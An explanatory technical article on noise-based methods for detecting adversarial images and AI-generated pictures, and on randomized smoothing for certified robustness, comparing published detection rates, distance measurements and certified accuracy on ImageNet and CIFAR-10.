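The detector caught 49% of adversarial images on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-10 against the most successful of its developers' own attacks, with a false alarm rate of 20%. Rejecting a random fifth of all images would catch 20%. At a 10% false alarm rate, its lowest detection rates were 26% on ImageNet and 19% on CIFAR-10. The attacks could shift every colour value by up to 0.1, which often left visible distortion. Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector that compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, caught almost no adversarial images on ImageNet under similar conditions.

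The detector did much better when the attacker didn't know about it. With shifts of at most 0.03, it caught about 98% of adversarial ImageNet images with a 5% false alarm rate.

Even with a 49% detection rate, the detector would be hard to use in practice. If 1,000 of a million incoming pictures were adversarial, it would catch 490 of them and reject 199,800 natural ones, so only about one in 400 rejected pictures would be adversarial. It is also slow, taking around five seconds per natural image. The noise test takes less than a tenth of a second, and the second test takes nearly all the rest.

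Yu and colleagues write that CIFAR-10 violates both their assumptions, and they advise using the detector only where both hold. The tolerance of σ = 0.01 is evidence that CIFAR-10 violates the noise assumption, but the evidence on the distance assumption is less clear. Counting steps towards any other class detected none of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the network's saturated probabilities, which made natural images take very many steps too. The step count therefore depends on the network's confidence as well as on distance, so a high count doesn't establish that natural CIFAR-10 images lie far from a boundary.

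### How low noise tolerance causes misses and false alarms

A noise test needs a network that tolerates noise, because weak noise rarely reverses an attack. In the half-space model, if an attacker has moved an image 0.05 past a flat boundary, noise returns it to its original class with probability Φ(−0.05/σ). This probability is 0.31 at σ = 0.1, but only about one in 3.5 million at σ = 0.01.

Strong noise therefore exposes the tampered image much better, but the detector can use it only if natural images mostly keep their labels under it. One network might change the label of 1% of a natural image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1, while a more fragile one reaches 1% at σ = 0.01. The natural image is then 0.23 from the boundary in the first network and 0.023 in the second. The table gives the chance that a single noisy copy changes label.

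| σ | Natural image, tolerant network | Natural image, fragile network | Tampered image, 0.05 past the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 1% | almost 0 |
| 0.03 | almost 0 | 22% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 41% | 31% |

One detector makes ten noisy copies of each image at σ = 0.1 and rejects the image if at least two copies change label. With the tolerant network, it catches 86% of such tampered images and rejects 0.4% of natural ones. With the fragile network, it rejects 96% of natural images. Lowering σ to 0.01 reduces that to 0.4%, but the detector then misses almost every tampered image.

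No noise level in between solves the problem. In the fragile network, the natural image is closer to the boundary than the tampered one, so noise of any strength changes the natural image's label more often. An attack that stopped 0.005 past the boundary would be as easy to detect at σ = 0.01 as the original attack is at σ = 0.1 in the tolerant network. But an attacker who can change the image further has no reason to stop there, and Yu and colleagues allowed the same maximum shift on both datasets.

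Their actual test uses probabilities, which can change before the label does, so these percentages don't predict its performance. But the example shows that, with a flat boundary, a noise test works only if tampered images lie closer to the boundary than natural ones do. *Attack as Defense* makes the same assumption and tests it without noise.

### Measuring distance with an attack

Zhao and colleagues argue that training reduces the network's error on each example and so tends to move the decision boundary away from natural images. Attackers usually try to keep their changes small, so adversarial images end up just past the boundary. Their detector therefore attacks every incoming image, counts the steps until the label changes, and rejects images that need few steps. Yu and colleagues' second test uses the same count but rejects images that need many.

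The two rules are compatible because they are designed for different attacks. An image from a simple attack lies close to the boundary and changes label quickly, while an image built to withstand noise lies deep inside the wrong class and changes label slowly. Natural images can fall between the two, so they can be far from the boundary compared with the first kind of adversarial image and close to it compared with the second.

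To check their assumption, Zhao and colleagues used CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest change needed to alter an image's label. They applied it to 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to adversarial versions made with four attacks. The table shows three of these attacks. FGSM takes a single step of fixed size, BIM takes many small steps, and Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

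| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.56 | 0.385 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

On CIFAR-10, the difference between natural and FGSM images is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. FGSM doesn't stop at the decision boundary, so its images can land well beyond it. The assumption holds much better for attacks that search for a small change, and better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

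The detection results follow the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen natural one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the detector used BIM as its own attack, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.998 for Carlini–Wagner images but 0.71 for FGSM images. They suspect that the classifier caused the low FGSM result, because it was right on only 80% of clean test images and most of them were easy to attack. With a better classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.90 for FGSM but fell to 0.92 for Carlini–Wagner.

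On CIFAR-10, the BIM detector needed 14 steps on average for adversarial images and 65 for natural ones, compared with one and four on ImageNet. With a threshold of two steps on ImageNet, it caught 95% of adversarial images and rejected about 10% of natural ones.

An attacker can defeat this rule by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class's region, but this requires a larger change to the image. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine their detector with adversarial training and a second detector for large changes. They report that this combination reduced the success rate of attacks designed against it from 72% to 0% on CIFAR-10.

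### A noise test that looks at direction

Unlike the method of Yu and colleagues, the one in *The Odds are Odd* considers which class gains when noise is added, as well as how much the output changes. A network gives each class a score before converting the scores into probabilities. If a tampered image is misclassified as y, noise tends to raise the score of its true class z relative to that of y. On a natural image, noise should have no such preferred direction.

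For every possible class z, the test measures the average change Δ in the score of z minus the score of y. It then compares this change with what is normal for natural images:

g = (Δ − m) / s.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the change for that pair of classes on natural images. The test rejects the image if g is above a threshold for any class z. The class with the largest excess also serves as an estimate of the true label.

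This calibration makes the test less dependent on noise tolerance. The test can work even if natural images react to noise, as long as adversarial ones react differently. Yu and colleagues instead use one threshold for the total change. Roth and colleagues tested their detector on three CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks, using a PGD attack that was not designed to evade it. They caught 94% to 99% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and over 99% on ImageNet, with false alarms between 0.2% and 1.9%. They caught 94% even with a four-layer CIFAR-10 network that had only 73.5% clean accuracy.

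Roth and colleagues' distance measurements contradict the assumption behind *Attack as Defense*. The average distance to the nearest boundary was 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for adversarial ones. The two results probably differ because the attacks were different. Roth and colleagues used PGD with a fixed limit on the change, which doesn't stop when it reaches the boundary. On average, the label changed 43% of the way along the straight path from a natural image to its adversarial version, so more than half of the path lay inside the wrong class.

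The test detects even adversarial images that lie farther from the boundary than natural ones, which suggests that the boundary curves around them. If it were flat, these images would be more stable under noise than natural ones. Roth and colleagues describe the region of wrong answers as a cone surrounded by the original class, so moving sideways in almost any direction brings the image closer to that class. Noise raised the probability of the original class but never made it the most likely one, so a test that checked only for a changed label would have missed these images.

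When the attacker knew about the test and averaged over 100 noise patterns at each step, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to between 71% and 81%, with a false alarm rate of 3% to 5%. Attacks in later evaluations defeated both this test and Yu and colleagues' detector. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) discusses the flaws found in this test.

### Telling real photographs from generated ones

Noise can also be used to look for AI-generated pictures, which no attacker has altered to cross a decision boundary. *RIGID* (He, Chen and Ho, 2024) assumes that real photographs are more stable under slight noise than generated pictures. It measures stability in a network's features, the numbers the network computes to describe a picture, rather than in its predicted labels.

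RIGID computes the features of a picture and of a noisy copy, then compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction and lower otherwise. It labels the picture as generated if the similarity is below a threshold. The threshold can come from real photographs alone, for example a value that 95% of their similarity scores exceed, so the method needs no generated pictures for training.

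He and colleagues computed the features with DINOv2. On pictures from nine generators trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for AEROBLADE, an earlier method that also needs no training. It ranged from 0.72 for DiT to 0.94 for BigGAN. On pictures of bedrooms, the average was 0.88, compared with 0.86 for a detector trained on 720,000 pictures.

The assumption holds better for some feature-computing networks than for others. In tests by He and colleagues, RIGID worked well with DINOv2 and with SAM, a model for outlining objects, but much less well with CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50. They suggest that DINOv2 and SAM take in the whole picture while the other two focus on parts of it. They also suggest that training on pictures without labels or captions helps, but this doesn't fully explain the result for SAM, which learned from marked outlines. Alternatively, noise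 may change the features of CLIP and ResNet-50 so much on every picture that the difference between real and generated ones disappears. Liu and colleagues did find DINOv2 more stable than CLIP, though this alone wouldn't explain the result for SAM.

Even with DINOv2, the opposite of this assumption can be true. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a version of RIGID on 800 real photographs and 100 pictures from each of seven generators. The table gives the AUROC at four noise levels. An AUROC below 0.5 means the method tends to rank generated pictures as more likely to be real than actual photographs.

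| Generator | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| GLIDE | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ADM | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| VQDM | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Midjourney | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Wukong | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| All seven together | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

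The average similarities show how the reversal happens for Stable Diffusion 1.5. At σ = 0.01, real photographs were barely more stable than generated pictures, with a similarity of 0.9952 against 0.9948. At σ = 0.05, the photographs had fallen to 0.947 and the generated pictures to 0.957. This fivefold increase in noise raised the loss of similarity elevenfold for the photographs and about eightfold for the generated pictures. At σ = 0.3, the generated pictures kept a similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.39 for the photographs.

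Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion and the related Wukong produce locally smooth pictures whose features withstand noise well. They say this is consistent with their measurements but unproven. They also ruled out differences in file format between the real and generated pictures as an explanation. After they saved all the pictures as JPEGs of the same quality, the results at σ = 0.05 were still reversed for both generators.

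These results also conflict with the original claim that RIGID isn't sensitive to its settings. He and colleagues reported good detection for noise levels up to 0.17, and found that RIGID beat the other detectors on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong. In the later test, overall AUROC fell from 0.79 at σ = 0.01 to 0.61 at σ = 0.10. That test used only 100 pictures per generator, so small differences between generators mean little, but the reversal at σ = 0.3 is too large to dismiss as a result of the small sample.

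*Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) describes a successor to RIGID that takes features from an intermediate layer, chosen using a training set. It uses blur instead of noise by default, but still assumes that the features of real photographs are more stable than those of generated images. Changing the layer can improve detection for one generator and worsen it for another. When Zhou and Wang switched from the last layer of DINOv2 to a middle one at σ = 0.05, the AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.52 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fell from 0.83 to 0.48 for VQDM.

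### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, used by Cohen and colleagues and by Carmon and colleagues, classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. A network called the base classifier labels each copy. The method measures stability under noise instead of assuming it.

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the second most common. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote stays the same for every change shorter than

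R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Suppose that at σ = 0.5 the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies as a hummingbird and 5% as a bee-eater, with the rest spread over other labels. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, so R = 0.25 × 2.92 = 0.73. No change to the image shorter than 0.73, in any direction, can alter the vote. A change of length 1 could shift one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps out of 255 each.

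The proof uses the base classifier that is easiest to fool. Among all classifiers that give the top label to a share p_A of the noisy copies, this is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. If the change has length r, the top label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). With two classes, the vote stays the same as long as this share is above one half, which means r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This is the same as the half-space formula, and because the flat boundary is the worst case, the guarantee holds for boundaries of any shape.

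The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the base classifier's answer on the clean image. A thin region of wrong answers near the image could fool the base classifier but would hardly affect the vote. The guarantee also applies when an attacker has already altered the image. If the altered image has certified radius R and the change was smaller than R, the original would have received the same label. That label can still be wrong, because the theorem guarantees only that it is stable.

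p_A has to be estimated, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a deliberately low estimate, so that each guarantee has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. They also replaced p_B with 1 − p_A, which can only shorten the radius. In the hummingbird example, this reduces R from 0.73 to 0.64, before allowing for sampling error. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the estimate of p_A is slightly below 1, so the largest radius they can guarantee is about 3.8σ.

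Because of this limit, the method can give only a small radius R for a network that tolerates little noise. At σ = 0.01, the level Yu and colleagues gave for their VGG-19, R can't exceed 0.038 even if every noisy copy gets the same label. Raising σ doesn't help if the network then labels the copies inconsistently. For a natural image whose label changes easily under noise, the method returns a shorter radius, or no answer if the vote is too close, rather than mistaking the image for an adversarial one.

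### Training for the noise, or removing it

Because the base classifier has to recognise very noisy images, Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with noise added at the same σ as in the vote. Training at a different σ gave worse results, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

The table shows their best certified accuracy at each guaranteed length, with the σ that produced it.

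| Guaranteed length | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (vote is correct) | 83% (σ = 0.12) | 67% (σ = 0.25) |
| 0.5 | 43% (σ = 0.50) | 49% (σ = 0.25) |
| 1.0 | 22% (σ = 0.50) | 37% (σ = 0.50) |
| 1.5 | 14% (σ = 1.00) | 29% (σ = 0.50) |
| 2.0 | – | 19% (σ = 1.00) |
| 3.0 | – | 12% (σ = 1.00) |

A larger σ allows a larger guaranteed radius but makes the vote less accurate. At radii of 0.5 and above, certified accuracy is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. This fits the averaging argument for larger pictures, because if averaging lets σ double without changing the vote, the guaranteed radius also doubles.

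Computing the guarantee took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on the hardware of the time. The vote alone is much faster. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per image, labelled 65% of ImageNet images correctly and gave no answer for 12%. With 10,000 copies, it labelled 69% correctly and gave no answer for 1%. An attacker can exploit the option to abstain with a change slightly shorter than R, which may leave the top label too narrowly ahead for a small number of copies to settle the vote.

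Later training methods, such as Carmon and colleagues' stability training, improved on these results.

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining an ordinary classifier by putting a denoiser, a program or network that removes noise, in front of it. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the guarantee still applies when the denoiser and classifier are treated as one. The denoiser only has to make the noisy copies recognisable to the classifier, but if it removes the features that distinguish two classes, the vote becomes less accurate or the radius shrinks.

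Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, use a simple denoising method that needs no training. They split each noisy image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and replace every pixel with the average of its group. If the groups were fixed in advance, averaging n pixels would divide the noise by √n. On ImageNet they used 1,000 groups of about 50 pixels each, which would reduce noise of σ = 0.5 to about 0.07. On CIFAR-10, whose 32×32 images have only 1,024 pixels, they used 250 groups of about four pixels each, which would only halve the noise.

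The groups depend on the noisy image, so the actual reduction can differ from this calculation. Superpixels can follow the outlines of objects and blur them less than a fixed grid of blocks would. Goli and Farnia report higher certified accuracy than plain randomized smoothing at the same σ, using pretrained ResNet-18 classifiers on both datasets. The benefit grew with the noise until the noise became too strong for the classifier to handle. Too few groups removed important detail, and too many left most of the noise in place, so the number had to be tuned for each dataset. Their ImageNet test covered only ten classes, so its results were easier to achieve than those of Cohen and colleagues on all 1,000.
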